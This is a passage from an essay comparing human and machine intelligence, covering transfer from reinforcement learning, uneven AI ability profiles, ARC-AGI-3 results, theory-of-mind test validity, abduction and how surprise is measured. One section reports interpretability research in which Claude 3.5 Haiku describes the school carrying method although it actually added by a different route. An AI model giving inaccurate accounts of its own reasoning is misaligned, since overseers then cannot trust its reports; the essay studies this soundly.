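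The two methods were supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce worked solutions, and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own attempts and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Although the subject matter was the same, the copies trained by reinforcement learning also improved in other fields, while those trained on worked solutions often got worse at things they could do before.

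In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), Cheng, Hao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models on six kinds of task, and found that improvement on untrained tasks also depends on the subject. Models got better at mathematics, programming and science even when trained on something else, but they got much better at logic puzzles, simulation or reading tables only when trained on those tasks. Cheng and colleagues suggested that this was because the models' original training text contains a great deal of mathematics, code and science, and much less of the rest.

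If that is right, some apparent transfer may come from a model using its existing capacities better rather than gaining new ones. A model that has read thousands of physics solutions may already be able to solve a physics problem but get it wrong because it answers without working through the steps. Practice at mathematics could teach it to work step by step, which would improve its physics answers without teaching it any physics or giving it abilities that its original training had not.

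These experiments show that training a language model in one subject can improve its performance in an unrelated one, which seldom happens in people, so the model's abilities are not separate in the way the five networks are. But the gains depend on the method and the subject, and neither study measured whether models became more likely to notice and investigate surprises.

### Uneven profiles

Moravec observed in *Mind Children* (1988) that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement. This is now known as *Moravec's paradox*. Minsky gave an example when he compared a program that passed a calculus exam with robots that struggled to stack blocks.

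Moravec's explanation was that natural selection had hundreds of millions of years to refine seeing and moving, so we do them without effort and don't realise how complicated they are. Abstract reasoning is recent, and we find it hard because we aren't very good at it. How hard a task feels to us is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine. But the paradox doesn't predict that machines will fail at everything people find easy. Language models, for example, learned to hold an ordinary conversation before they could reliably do long multiplication.

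Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, described four related mistakes in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021):

- People treat success at a narrow task as a step towards general intelligence.
- They assume that what is easy for people will be easy for machines, and that what is hard for people will be hard for machines.
- They describe programs and benchmarks with words for human abilities, such as "reading" or "understanding", and then take the words literally.
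- They assume that intelligence is all in the brain and could do without a body.

To illustrate the first, Mitchell quoted the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. The comparison fits a chess program better than a language model, whose skills extend to many subjects and partly improve together. But her warning still applies to any ability the tests don't cover. For example, Haznitrama and colleagues tested up to ten models on visual puzzles that require working out the rule behind a grid of shapes and filling in the missing one. The scores correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on 11 standard benchmarks. Ten models are too few for a precise figure, but in this group the benchmark average barely predicted which models would solve the puzzles.

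Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) tried to measure a whole profile in *A Definition of AGI*. For them, an artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of an adult with a good education. Using a widely accepted classification of human mental abilities, they divided cognition into ten parts, each worth 10 points. They scored two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

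| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The totals depend on the choice to give every ability the same weight. The scores for individual abilities are more interesting. GPT-5 had full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories, a combination rarely found in people, because someone who couldn't form lasting memories could never have learned the mathematics. A language model learns its mathematics during training, and its parameters normally stay fixed during later conversations. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a system could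 score 90 in total and still be badly handicapped by this kind of amnesia.

This profile is compatible with a general factor that accounts for 75% of the variation. Factor analyses of language models leave out the abilities that no model has, just as studies of *g* leave out the abilities that practically everyone has. If every model scores zero for storing memories, the gap doesn't show up in the analysis.

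### Six months of ARC-AGI-3

A gap in an AI system's profile of abilities may not last. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that designs tests of machine intelligence, released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions. The player has to work out what the controls do, the rules and how to win. People can solve all of the games, but the best score by a leading model at the time was 0.50%.

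In July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Foundation's standard *harness*, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with a different harness, which used features designed by OpenAI to manage what information stays available to the model as a game goes on. The Foundation treats 62.7% as the score to compare with those of other models.

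In March, language models could solve olympiad problems but scored only 0.50% on the games, so their ability in mathematics did not show that they could work out a simple game. By September, language models could do it, so the low score did not show that they would be unable to for many years. Neither the high scores in mathematics nor the low score on the games was a good guide to what the next models would do.

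The two September scores also show how much a measurement of capacity depends on the test conditions. The model was the same both times, and the 37-percentage-point difference came from the software around it. If only the standard harness had been used, we might have concluded that GPT-6 Astra could not solve many games that it could solve.

A published benchmark also gives developers a target, and they can train models on similar games even if the test games are secret. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 may therefore have risen faster than models' general ability to work out what to do in unfamiliar situations, and we can't assume that gaps no published test measures are closing at the same speed.

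### LeCun and Hassabis on general intelligence

In December 2025 Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis argued publicly about whether general intelligence exists. LeCun said people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, which makes no sense because human intelligence is highly specialised. Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He said that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but that brains and today's large AI models can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

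LeCun answered that they were largely disagreeing about vocabulary. He accepted that a trained person with an endless supply of pens and paper could compute anything a computer can. But for most problems, he said, a person would be hopelessly inefficient. He supported this with a calculation:

1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each is either on or off, the eye can send 2^1,000,000 different patterns, or about 10^301,030.
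2. A simple visual task gives a yes or no answer to every pattern. There are therefore 2^(10^301,030) possible tasks.
3. A brain has about 10¹⁴ connections. If 32 bits are enough to describe each one, 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits describe the whole brain.
4. So there are at most 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) different brains, and all of them together could perform only a minute fraction of the possible tasks.

The calculation is correct, but it doesn't count against Hassabis, who had already said that no finite system can be good at everything. Almost all of these tasks are also lists of yeses and noes with no pattern, and nobody would want to perform them. The same calculation would show that every computer is highly specialised.

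The disagreement is partly about whether "general" should mean "able to learn anything in principle" or "good at most things in practice". It is also about how well people and machines learn useful tasks that are unlike anything evolution or training prepared them for. Experiments on transfer and tests with unfamiliar games can help settle this factual question, but redefining "general" can't.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, distinguish generality from what they call realism. Generality means performing well on a wide range of tasks. Realism is the belief that a single underlying property called intelligence produces that performance. They argue that a system can be general without any such property, and that generality is all we need to evaluate. For example, a model made of a thousand unrelated networks would be general if it did a thousand different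 jobs well.

Their view suggests a way to judge untested abilities without relying on a general factor. Suppose a company lists every task in a job, picks 100 at random and finds that a model can do 95 of them. The company can then expect the model to do roughly 91% to 99% of the whole list, whether the model's skills come from one capacity or from thousands. Opinion polls work the same way, and the method requires only that the sample be random.

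Benchmark designers favour tasks with a definite answer that a computer can mark, and they usually tell the model what to look for, so benchmarks are far from a random sample of what people do. A model could get full marks on many of them without ever identifying something it wasn't asked about.

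## What human tests show when machines take them

Researchers now give language models psychological tests of abilities that most benchmarks leave out, such as working out what somebody else believes. We may learn much less from a model's score than from the same score in a child, because psychologists have checked what these tests measure in people but not in models.

A test has *construct validity* if it measures the capacity it is meant to measure. Whether it does depends on who takes it. An optician's letter chart measures eyesight in most adults, but a three-year-old with perfect sight may fail because she doesn't know her letters, and a nearly blind man may pass because he has learned the chart by heart.

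Psychologists validate a test for people by checking whether those who pass it also show the ability in everyday life. They also check whether children start to pass at about the age when they start to show the ability elsewhere, and whether a good memory or a large vocabulary is enough to pass. They can then rely on the test with the next person, because she has a similar body, brain and upbringing and is likely to make similar mistakes. A language model differs in all these respects. Its training text may contain the test and its answers many times, or the model may fail at a part of the task that no person finds difficult.

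### Theory-of-mind tests

*Theory of mind* is the ability to work out what other people know, believe and want. In the standard test, called the false-belief task, a child hears a story about someone who lacks information the child has, and must say what that person thinks. Most three-year-olds answer with what they themselves know to be true, while most five-year-olds answer correctly.

In early 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported, in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, that a version of GPT-3.5 solved 93% of such problems, about as many as nine-year-olds do. Within weeks another psychologist, Tomer Ullman, replied with *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*. One of his alterations was to make a bag transparent:

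| | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| The bag | Full of popcorn, but the label says "chocolate" | Full of popcorn, but the label says "chocolate" |
| What Sam can see | Not what is inside | What is inside, because the bag is transparent |
| What Sam thinks is in it after reading the label | Chocolate | Popcorn |
| The model's answer | Chocolate | Chocolate |

Anyone who understands why Sam is wrong about the first bag can see why she is right about the second. The model gave the same answer to both, so it may have answered the original correctly by following a familiar pattern of words, in which a character who reads a misleading label believes it.

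Ullman concluded that failures like this should count for more than a high average score. A success is good evidence of a capacity only if it wasn't a fluke, and altering the story is a way to check that.

Kosinski's 2024 version, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks*, used a much stricter test. Each of his 40 problems now came in eight variants, including some in which the character knew the truth, with two questions per variant. A model got credit for a problem only if it answered all 16 questions correctly. A model that answered by coin toss would have a 1 in 65,536 chance of getting credit for a problem, and one that always trusted the label would have none. GPT-3.5 now solved 20% of the problems and GPT-4 solved 75%, about as many as six-year-olds. These results confirmed Ullman's doubts about GPT-3.5 but gave better evidence of theory of mind in GPT-4.

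Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, compared language models with 1,907 people on a wider set of tests. GPT-4 did at least as well as people on tests of false beliefs, hints and misdirection, but worse at recognising a faux pas. In one faux pas story, a visitor tells her friend that the curtains are horrible, when the friend has just bought them. The test asks whether the visitor knew the curtains were new. GPT-4 tended to answer such questions by saying that the story didn't contain enough information to tell. When the researchers asked instead whether it was more likely that the character knew or didn't know, GPT-4 gave the right answer, so it could make the inference but hadn't stated it as a definite conclusion.

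Llama 2, a model from Meta, did better than people on the faux pas test. The researchers then changed the stories so that the speaker probably knew the fact that made her remark offensive, but Llama 2 still answered that she didn't. Always giving that answer earns full marks on the original stories. The original test therefore overstated Llama 2's ability, while it had understated GPT-4's.

### Predicting what someone will do and acting on it

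Later studies tested whether models use what they can work out about other people. In *SimpleToM* (2024), Gu, Tafjord and colleagues wrote very short stories, such as one in which Mary takes a closed tin of crisps to the supermarket checkout without knowing that the crisps are mouldy. GPT-4o nearly always answered correctly that Mary didn't know. It was right only about half the time when asked whether she would pay for the crisps or report the mould. It did much better when the researchers reminded it of its answer about what Mary knew.

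Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in games, and argued in *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* that it makes most such tests misleading. If you can predict that your opponent in rock-paper-scissors will always play rock, you will play paper. Several models could predict what very simple partners would do but often failed to choose the best response. Someone testing a person can ask only for the prediction and assume the right response would follow, but these models' predictions were a poor guide to their responses.

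These results don't establish what the models of late 2026 can do, since a weakness may disappear within months, as it did with the ARC-AGI-3 games. But the problem with the tests remains. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025), Hu, Sosa and Ullman attributed much of the disagreement to researchers not having settled whether a model needs to match only people's behaviour or also how they arrive at it.

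In tests of abilities other than theory of mind, too, a score may not mean the same thing for a person and a model, even when the questions are identical. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) compared how people and three models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged the logic of comments on news headlines. Some judges also learned whether a person, an AI or both had written the comments. This information biased people more than the models. A person who resists it is probably concentrating on the argument. A model might do the same, or the information might have little effect on its ratings whether or not it can follow the argument. The models also rated each comment without any memory of the others, which people can't do.

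### When a failed test hides a capacity

Cognitive scientists call an underlying capacity *competence* and what someone does on a test *performance*. The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020) that people who compare humans and machines should distinguish the two, as they already do with children and animals.

Image classifiers sometimes give a confident label to a picture of nothing in particular, such as "school bus" for a pattern of yellow and black stripes. A classifier has to choose from a fixed list of labels, which may not include "stripes", so this error does not necessarily show that it fails to see what a person would see. When Zhou and Firestone (2019) asked people to guess which label a machine had given, most did better than chance, so people and machines were less different under similar restrictions than they had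 seemed.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, complain that researchers apply the distinction in only one direction. Researchers suspect that a machine that does well succeeded without the ability being tested, but rarely consider that one that does badly may have the ability, like a student who knows the subject but panics. *Anthropomorphism* is the familiar mistake of seeing human qualities in a machine too readily. Millière and Rathkopf call the opposite mistake, holding machines to human standards without good reason, *anthropocentric bias*.

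One form of this bias is to overlook demands that a test makes beyond the capacity in question. For example, we could test whether a model can tell that "every child has studied" is grammatical and "every child have studied" isn't by asking it which sentence is better. But this also requires the model to make judgements about grammar, which many fluent speakers find hard. Hu and Frank measured the probability that models gave to each sentence, and this often showed a better grasp of grammar than asking did. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same point to false-belief tests. A model trained only to predict text may be unable to answer in the required format, even though it gives the right ending of the story a higher probability than the wrong one.

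People and machines may also take the same test under unequal conditions. Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat language models at making verbs agree with their subjects in long, nested sentences. Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models got only the sentences. When he gave the models a few examples before the task, they did as well as people or better.

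A model may also fail a test because it has done too little computation. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing as many times as the researchers choose. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who was putting glow sticks in jars to make lamps, but needed larger jars because the ___ were too big. The model favoured "jars" after a few repetitions and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more. Stopping it early would have made it seem unable to solve the problem.

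People make mistakes on these tests too. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) uses Cameron Buckner's word *anthropofabulation* for judging other systems against an exaggerated picture of human ability. A critic does this when they treat each grammatical error by a model as proof that it has no grammar, but put the same error in a person down to tiredness.

However, if every failure can be blamed on bad conditions, no test can count against a machine. A dispute about letter puzzles illustrates the difficulty. In one such puzzle, if A B C becomes A B E, then M N O becomes M N Q, because the last letter moves two places along. Webb and colleagues found in 2023 that language models could match or beat the average person at puzzles like this. Lewis and Mitchell then put the alphabet in a made-up order, and the models did worse. They concluded that the models lacked a general ability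 to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new puzzles also required counting places in an unfamiliar list, which the models did badly.

This reply can be tested. If counting is the obstacle, a model should solve the puzzles once it has help with counting, and Webb and colleagues reported that GPT-4 did so when it could write and run code. The dispute also shows that an alteration is more informative when it adds little difficulty. Making the bag transparent changes the correct answer but makes the story hardly any harder. Scrambling the alphabet adds work, so a lower score has at least two possible explanations.

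### Controls from research on animals

People who study animals have dealt with these problems for over a century. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) recommends testing AI with methods from animal research, because those methods guard against both crediting a system with a capacity it lacks and missing one it has.

Early experiments suggested that dogs couldn't keep track of hidden objects. The experimenter put a reward in a container, moved the container behind a screen, left the reward there and showed the dog the empty container. Dogs often failed to find the reward. Later research showed that the container distracted the dogs, and they followed it instead of the reward. Psychologists then tested the ability in several independent ways, and the results now suggest that dogs have it.

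Voudouris and colleagues give a comparable example for language models, which have often done badly at sums with large numbers. These models receive text in chunks called tokens, and a common number such as 100 may be one token. A long number can therefore be split at awkward places, as if a pupil had to add "a hundred, a hundred, a hundred" to "ninety-nine, ninety-nine, ninety-nine". Models do much better when researchers reduce this problem, so the poor results came partly from how the numbers were split.

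The opposite mistake is to credit a system with a capacity it lacks, as people did with Clever Hans, a horse in Germany in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. When the psychologist Oskar Pfungst had people ask Hans questions whose answers they didn't know, he could no longer answer. He had been reacting to slight movements that people made unintentionally when he reached the right number. Asking a language model whether anything in a set of results looks odd may give it a similar cue, since people seldom ask that when everything looks normal. A fair test would also ask the same question about results that contain nothing odd and count the false alarms.

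The suspicion was justified for some image classifiers. They recognised common objects more accurately than people did, but their accuracy collapsed when researchers altered the pictures in ways people couldn't see. Voudouris and colleagues take this to show that the classifiers relied mostly on superficial features such as texture. Tests on ordinary photographs wouldn't have shown this, because texture and shape usually indicate the same object in them.

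### Adding 36 and 59

A machine that passes a test with every control in place may still not do the task as people do. Researchers at Anthropic traced how one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds two numbers (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). They built an approximate copy of the model from parts that are easier to interpret, and followed which parts influenced the answer.

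To add 36 and 59, the model used two paths at once. One roughly estimated the total, while the other worked out only the last digit, which is 5 whenever one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. If the estimate puts the total between 88 and 97, the answer must be 95, because no other number in that range ends in 5.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. It had presumably learned that explanation from text by people explaining sums. Teachers ask pupils to show their working because it usually reveals what they did, but the model's explanation did not reveal how it had reached its answer.

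The difference between the model's method and the human one doesn't show that the model can't add. Millière and Rathkopf use the term *mechanistic chauvinism* for the mistake of assuming that any method unlike the human one isn't a real ability. They propose asking how general the method is. A system that had memorised the answers for all 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers couldn't add three-digit numbers. A system that combines an estimate with the last digit needs to memorise only 100 pairs of digits, and it can add numbers it has never seen together. People also memorise sums of single digits, such as 6 + 9 = 15.

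Matching mistakes wouldn't show that the methods match either. A pupil who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85 instead of 95, and so does a system whose estimate is ten too low. It would take many more sums to tell them apart. The pupil's answers would be too low only when there was something to carry, whereas the system's estimates could also be too high, or wrong in sums with no carrying.

### From matching behaviour to matching mechanism

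Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, set out a common argument in cognitive science that overlooks this difference:

1. If a model's results correlate with human behaviour or brain activity, the model does what people do.
2. This model's results correlate with them.
3. So this model does what people do.

The argument is valid, but premise 1 is false because different processes can produce the same results. People can easily confuse this premise with the more plausible claim that if a model does what people do, its results will correlate with theirs. That claim doesn't support the conclusion, just as a wet pavement doesn't prove that it rained, since somebody may have washed it.

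Guest and Martin also point out that researchers don't treat premise 1 as true when it is inconvenient. A network may label a panda as a gibbon after an invisible change to the photograph, which no person would do. By the logic of premise 1, the network's results shouldn't have correlated with people's, but researchers usually conclude that the network needs adjustment.

Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij, in *Modern Alchemy*, explain the error by comparing porcelain with computers. European potters spent centuries trying to copy Chinese porcelain. The more properties their product shared with the original, such as whiteness and translucency, the more reason they had to think they had made the same material. But when two computers give the same results, on however many programs, this doesn't show that their insides are alike. In the 1960s the American company RCA advertised a machine that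 used the same instructions as IBM's System/360 but had quite different internal logic. Engineers in the Soviet bloc also built machines that ran IBM's software, and one of these combined internal features that no single IBM model had.

If a model matches people on a test by a different method, we can credit it with what it did on the test, but the human method doesn't tell us where it will fail. Similarly, the Soviet machines ran IBM's programs on different circuits, so a repairman who knew only IBM's circuits would have been bad at predicting how they would break down.

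### Whether the evidence that suffices for people suffices for machines

Chen and colleagues, who argued in *Nature* that AI already has human-level intelligence, think that critics ask more of machines than they ask of each other. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes the main steps, which amount to this:

1. We judge that other people have general intelligence from their behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads.
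2. The same evidence should count in the same way for a machine.
3. The best language models supply as much of this evidence as people do, or more.
4. So the best language models have general intelligence.

By general intelligence, Chen and colleagues mean the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can do. They don't rely on any single test, but one of their examples is the Turing test, in which a judge holds typed conversations and tries to pick out the machine. Johnson reports that in March 2025 judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, much more often than they chose the actual people. Chen and colleagues add that people also make things up and misremember, so a machine's errors don't rule out general intelligence.

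The philosopher Edward Feser rejects premise 2. In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026), he holds that intelligence consists in forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning from one proposition to another. He argues that a definition based on tasks can't distinguish intelligence from an imitation of it, just as defining gold as a yellow metal can't distinguish it from fool's gold. Chen and colleagues present real intelligence as the best explanation of what the models do. Feser thinks there is nothing to explain, because we already know that engineers designed these systems to imitate intelligence by processing symbols without regard to their meaning. He says nobody weighs the evidence on whether a stage magician has supernatural powers, because we know what kind of methods magicians use.

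Like Searle's Chinese room, Feser's argument would apply however well a machine performed. One of his readers asked whether there was anything a computer could never do because it lacked intelligence. Feser mentions in his essay that AI programs can often be tripped up, but he allows that more data or better algorithms might fix this and make the imitation more convincing. If so, his argument sets no clear limit on what machines can do.

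The philosopher Tim Maudlin, in a comment on the Daily Nous article, gives a stronger reason to doubt premise 2. When we judge a person by her behaviour, part of our evidence is that she has a human brain and isn't secretly looking up the answers, and we lack that evidence for a machine. He points out that a quick glance is normally enough to recognise an apple, but not if you know that many people have been working hard to make things that only look like apples. Maudlin is discussing whether a machine is intelligent, but his point applies equally to what it can do. The visitor's remark about the curtains is a good test of a person because we know so much else about people. Llama 2 got full marks with a fixed answer because that knowledge didn't apply to it.

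Marcus and his co-authors Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro also dispute premise 3, using behavioural evidence from *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025), which compared how language models, people and expert organisations judged the reliability of news outlets. The models often reached the same verdict as people. But according to Marcus and his co-authors, people became less confident or withheld judgement when evidence was thin or conflicting, whereas models tended to stay confident, even when told in the material that the evidence was uncertain. If that is right, comparing only the verdicts would miss this difference, which matters to anyone who relies on those verdicts.

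The study supports a narrower conclusion than theirs. It gives a specific reason not to assume that a model which agrees with people about clear cases will hesitate where they do. But the models also flagged conspiracy theories, sensationalism and bias, which experts also look for, so their criteria overlapped with human ones. And misplaced confidence on one task doesn't show that a model lacks judgement in general, any more than GPT-4's excessive caution about the curtains showed that it couldn't work out what the visitor knew.

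Chen and colleagues accept that, unlike people, language models don't form their own goals or start anything unprompted. They argue that intelligence doesn't require this, and compare the models to the oracle at Delphi, which answered only when someone consulted it. An oracle might well be intelligent in their sense, but if it had seen Fleming's culture plate, it wouldn't have mentioned it until someone asked.

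## What noticing a surprise involves, and the claim that computers cannot do it

The computer scientist Erik Larson argued in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that people constantly use a kind of inference that nobody knows how to give a computer. If he is right, a computer could perhaps have recorded that the colonies on Fleming's plate had dissolved, but could not have come up with the idea that the mould was making something.

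### From a surprising fact to a hypothesis

The inference Larson has in mind is abduction. Charles Sanders Peirce, the American philosopher who named it, gave it roughly this form in 1903:

1. Someone observes a surprising fact, C.
2. If A were true, C would be a matter of course.
3. So there is reason to suspect that A is true.

In Fleming's case, C is the clear ring around the mould, and A is the hypothesis that the mould makes a substance which destroys staphylococci.

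The conclusion is only a suspicion, because other hypotheses would also explain the ring. Someone might have splashed disinfectant on the plate, for example. A fresh plate can be used to test the two hypotheses, because the mould should have the same effect there if it caused the ring, but not if disinfectant did.

In 1958 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out a gap in Peirce's account. The hypothesis, A, already appears in step 2, so somebody must have thought of it before the inference starts. Peirce's form therefore explains why a hypothesis is worth testing, but not how anyone comes up with it. This matters for computers, because choosing from a list is much easier than starting without one. A program that diagnoses car faults can compare the symptoms with a table of known faults and pick the best match, but Fleming had no table of reasons why bacteria dissolve near mould.

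### Larson's argument

The New Atlantis' *Can Machines Have Common Sense?*, a review of Larson's book, retells his example from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Murders in the Rue Morgue". The killer of two people left plenty of money behind and forced one of the bodies up a chimney. Witnesses heard what they took for a gruff voice speaking a foreign language. The detective, Dupin, guesses that the killer was an orangutan. Larson holds that older AI programs worked by deduction, applying rules that people had written, that machine learning works by induction, finding regularities in data, and that neither would lead from those clues to an orangutan.

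Another review, from the Independent Institute, reduces the main argument of the book to this:

1. Human-level intelligence requires abduction.
2. No one knows how to program abduction.
3. So computers don't have human-level intelligence.

The reviewer objects that Larson shows how hard it would be to program abduction but never gives a solid argument that it can't be done. The reviewer suggests changing "Can't" to "Don't" in the book's subtitle, *Why Computers Can't Think the Way We Do*. Larson seems to accept this limit on his argument. According to The New Atlantis, he calls human-level AI a "scientific unknown" and mainly denies that it is inevitable.

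Even the weaker conclusion needs a further premise, that a computer can do only what somebody knows how to program. This was true of Slagle's calculus program, but it isn't true of systems that learn. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, adds two numbers by combining a rough estimate with the last digit, a method it learned in training and that nobody at Anthropic programmed. Larson could reply that training is induction, so a trained system can only detect regularities. But a system needn't reason in the same way as the process that produced it, since natural selection doesn't reason at all and it produced people who do.

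The argument also depends on how much the word "abduction" covers. Larson follows Peirce in counting even the recognition of an azalea as abduction. If he is right, the premise that intelligence requires abduction is plausible, but the premise that computers cannot do it is doubtful, because software can recognise azaleas. If abduction means a leap like Copernicus's idea that the Earth goes round the Sun, it is more plausible that computers cannot do it, but false that intelligence requires it, since most intelligent people never make such a leap.

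Larson's argument is strongest for cases in between, such as working out why the milk is on the doorstep of the wrong house. Fleming's guess was also of this kind. We can find out whether machines make such guesses only by testing them on new cases, because a language model that blames the orangutan in Poe's story may already have read it.

### Being surprising and being surprised

Turing discussed a version of Lovelace's objection according to which machines can never surprise us. He answered that they surprised him all the time, often because he had calculated carelessly. But a machine can surprise people without being surprised itself. In 2016 the program AlphaGo surprised experts with a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol, and they changed their ideas about the game as a result. The program had merely found a move it rated highly.

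To be surprised in the relevant sense, a system needs an expectation of its own and a way of responding when that expectation fails. The response can be small or large. A commuter whose bus is two minutes late predicted wrongly but doesn't need to rethink how buses work, whereas Fleming's plate gave him a reason to rethink what mould could do.

An essay on automated research, *What Gets Lost When Science Is Optimised*, claims that automated systems don't register surprise unless someone has explicitly encoded it as a metric for them to calculate. It warns that automated laboratories tend to filter out noise and discard unusual results, though discoveries have often begun with such results. Software of this kind can already detect odd results, but it then deletes them, much as Fleming's colleagues would have discarded the plate.

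### Infants and an impossible toy

People start to investigate surprises before they can talk. Stahl and Feigenson (2015), in *Observing the unexpected enhances infants’ learning and exploration*, showed 11-month-old infants a toy that rolled down a ramp and behind a screen, towards a wall. When the experimenter removed the screen, some infants saw the toy resting against the wall, while others saw it on the far side, as if it had passed through it. In another version, the toy either slid along a surface or went over the edge and stayed in mid-air.

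Forty infants then had a minute to play with this toy and a new one. Those who had seen an ordinary event explored both toys about equally, while those who had seen an impossible event preferred the toy from that event. They also tended to bang a toy that had passed through a wall and to drop one that had floated.

Each group had only ten infants, and the result for dropping just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The infants might also have been trying to make the strange event happen again, or might just have been excited. In *Violations of expectation trigger infants to search for explanations*, Perez and Feigenson (2022) tested whether infants wanted an explanation. A first experiment with 46 infants confirmed that they explored a toy more after it seemed to pass through a wall. In a second experiment, the experimenter then showed the infants a large hole in the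 wall, and their extra interest in the toy disappeared. The same thing happened with a new group of infants. The longer they looked at the hole, the more they ignored the toy.

Psychologists still disagree about why infants look longer at impossible events. According to *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain*, some suspect that unusual visual features are enough to explain it. Such features would not easily explain the effect of the hole, because the infants had already seen the toy on the wrong side of the wall.

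These infants had a lot of help, though. The experimenter chose the event, told them to look and put the toy within reach, and they had nothing else to do.

### Radiologists and a gorilla

Adults who are busy with another task can miss something far more obvious. Drew, Vo and Wolfe (2013), in *The invisible gorilla strikes again*, asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, small lumps that may be cancerous. The researchers inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, in the last scan. Twenty of the radiologists didn't notice it, although eye tracking showed that most of them had looked straight at it. They could all see the gorilla when the researchers showed them the picture afterwards, so they had the capacity to notice it but hadn't used that capacity during the search.

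Training helps somewhat. None of the untrained people who did the same task noticed the gorilla. *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* mentions similar results for basketball players watching a film of a ball game, but also reports that expertise can make people more likely to miss such things.

Radiologists can also miss things that, unlike a gorilla, are medically important. In *The invisible breast cancer* (2021), Williams and colleagues found that 66% of radiologists who were looking for lung nodules missed a breast tumour 9 centimetres across. In a second group, asked to look for a wider range of abnormalities, only 3% missed it. What people notice therefore depends heavily on what they are asked to look for.

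People who do notice an anomaly may still do nothing about it. In *The Role of Anomalous Data in Knowledge Acquisition* (1993), Clark Chinn and William Brewer identified seven ways in which scientists and students respond to data that contradict their theories. Suppose a bacteriologist believes that moulds have no effect on staphylococci, and then sees a plate like Fleming's:

| Response | What the bacteriologist might say |
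|---|---|
| Ignore the data | Nothing |
| Reject the data | "Somebody spilled disinfectant on it." |
| Exclude the data from the theory's subject | "That's a question for a mould specialist." |
| Put the data aside for now | "I can't explain it yet, but someone will." |
| Reinterpret the data | "Those colonies were dying of old age." |
| Adjust the theory slightly | "Moulds affect only weakened staphylococci." |
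| Change the theory | "Some moulds kill staphylococci." |

Only the last response gives up the original belief. The others aren't always mistakes, since many odd results come from spills and faulty equipment, and a scientist who changed her theory every time would never make progress. She has to judge which anomalies are worth pursuing. People do this unreliably, so a machine that sometimes judges wrongly may still do as well as they do.

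### Two measures of surprise

Researchers measure surprise in two main ways. The *surprisal* of an event measures how improbable it was. If the event had probability *p*, its surprisal is log₂(1/*p*) bits. *Bayesian surprise* measures how much the event changes an observer's beliefs. To calculate it, we multiply the new probability of each hypothesis by log₂(new probability/old probability) and add up the results.

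Suppose an observer gives a probability of 0.1 to hypothesis A, that a mould makes a substance which destroys bacteria. She expects a clear ring around the mould with probability 0.9 if A is true and 0.01 if A is false. She then sees a ring.

- **Probability of a ring:** 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.099
- **Surprisal:** log₂(1/0.099) ≈ 3.3 bits
- **New probability of A:** (0.1 × 0.9)/0.099 ≈ 0.91
- **Bayesian surprise:** 0.91 × log₂(0.91/0.1) + 0.09 × log₂(0.09/0.9) ≈ 2.6 bits

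This is also a numerical version of Peirce's inference. The ring was improbable and A would make it probable, so A goes from unlikely to likely. But the calculation works only because A was on the observer's list from the start, so it does not fill Frankfurt's gap.

An event can have high surprisal but no Bayesian surprise. Suppose the observer reads a ten-digit number from a machine she knows is random. Any particular number has a probability of 1 in 10 billion, so its surprisal is about 33 bits, ten times that of the ring. Its Bayesian surprise is zero, because she has learned nothing about the machine.

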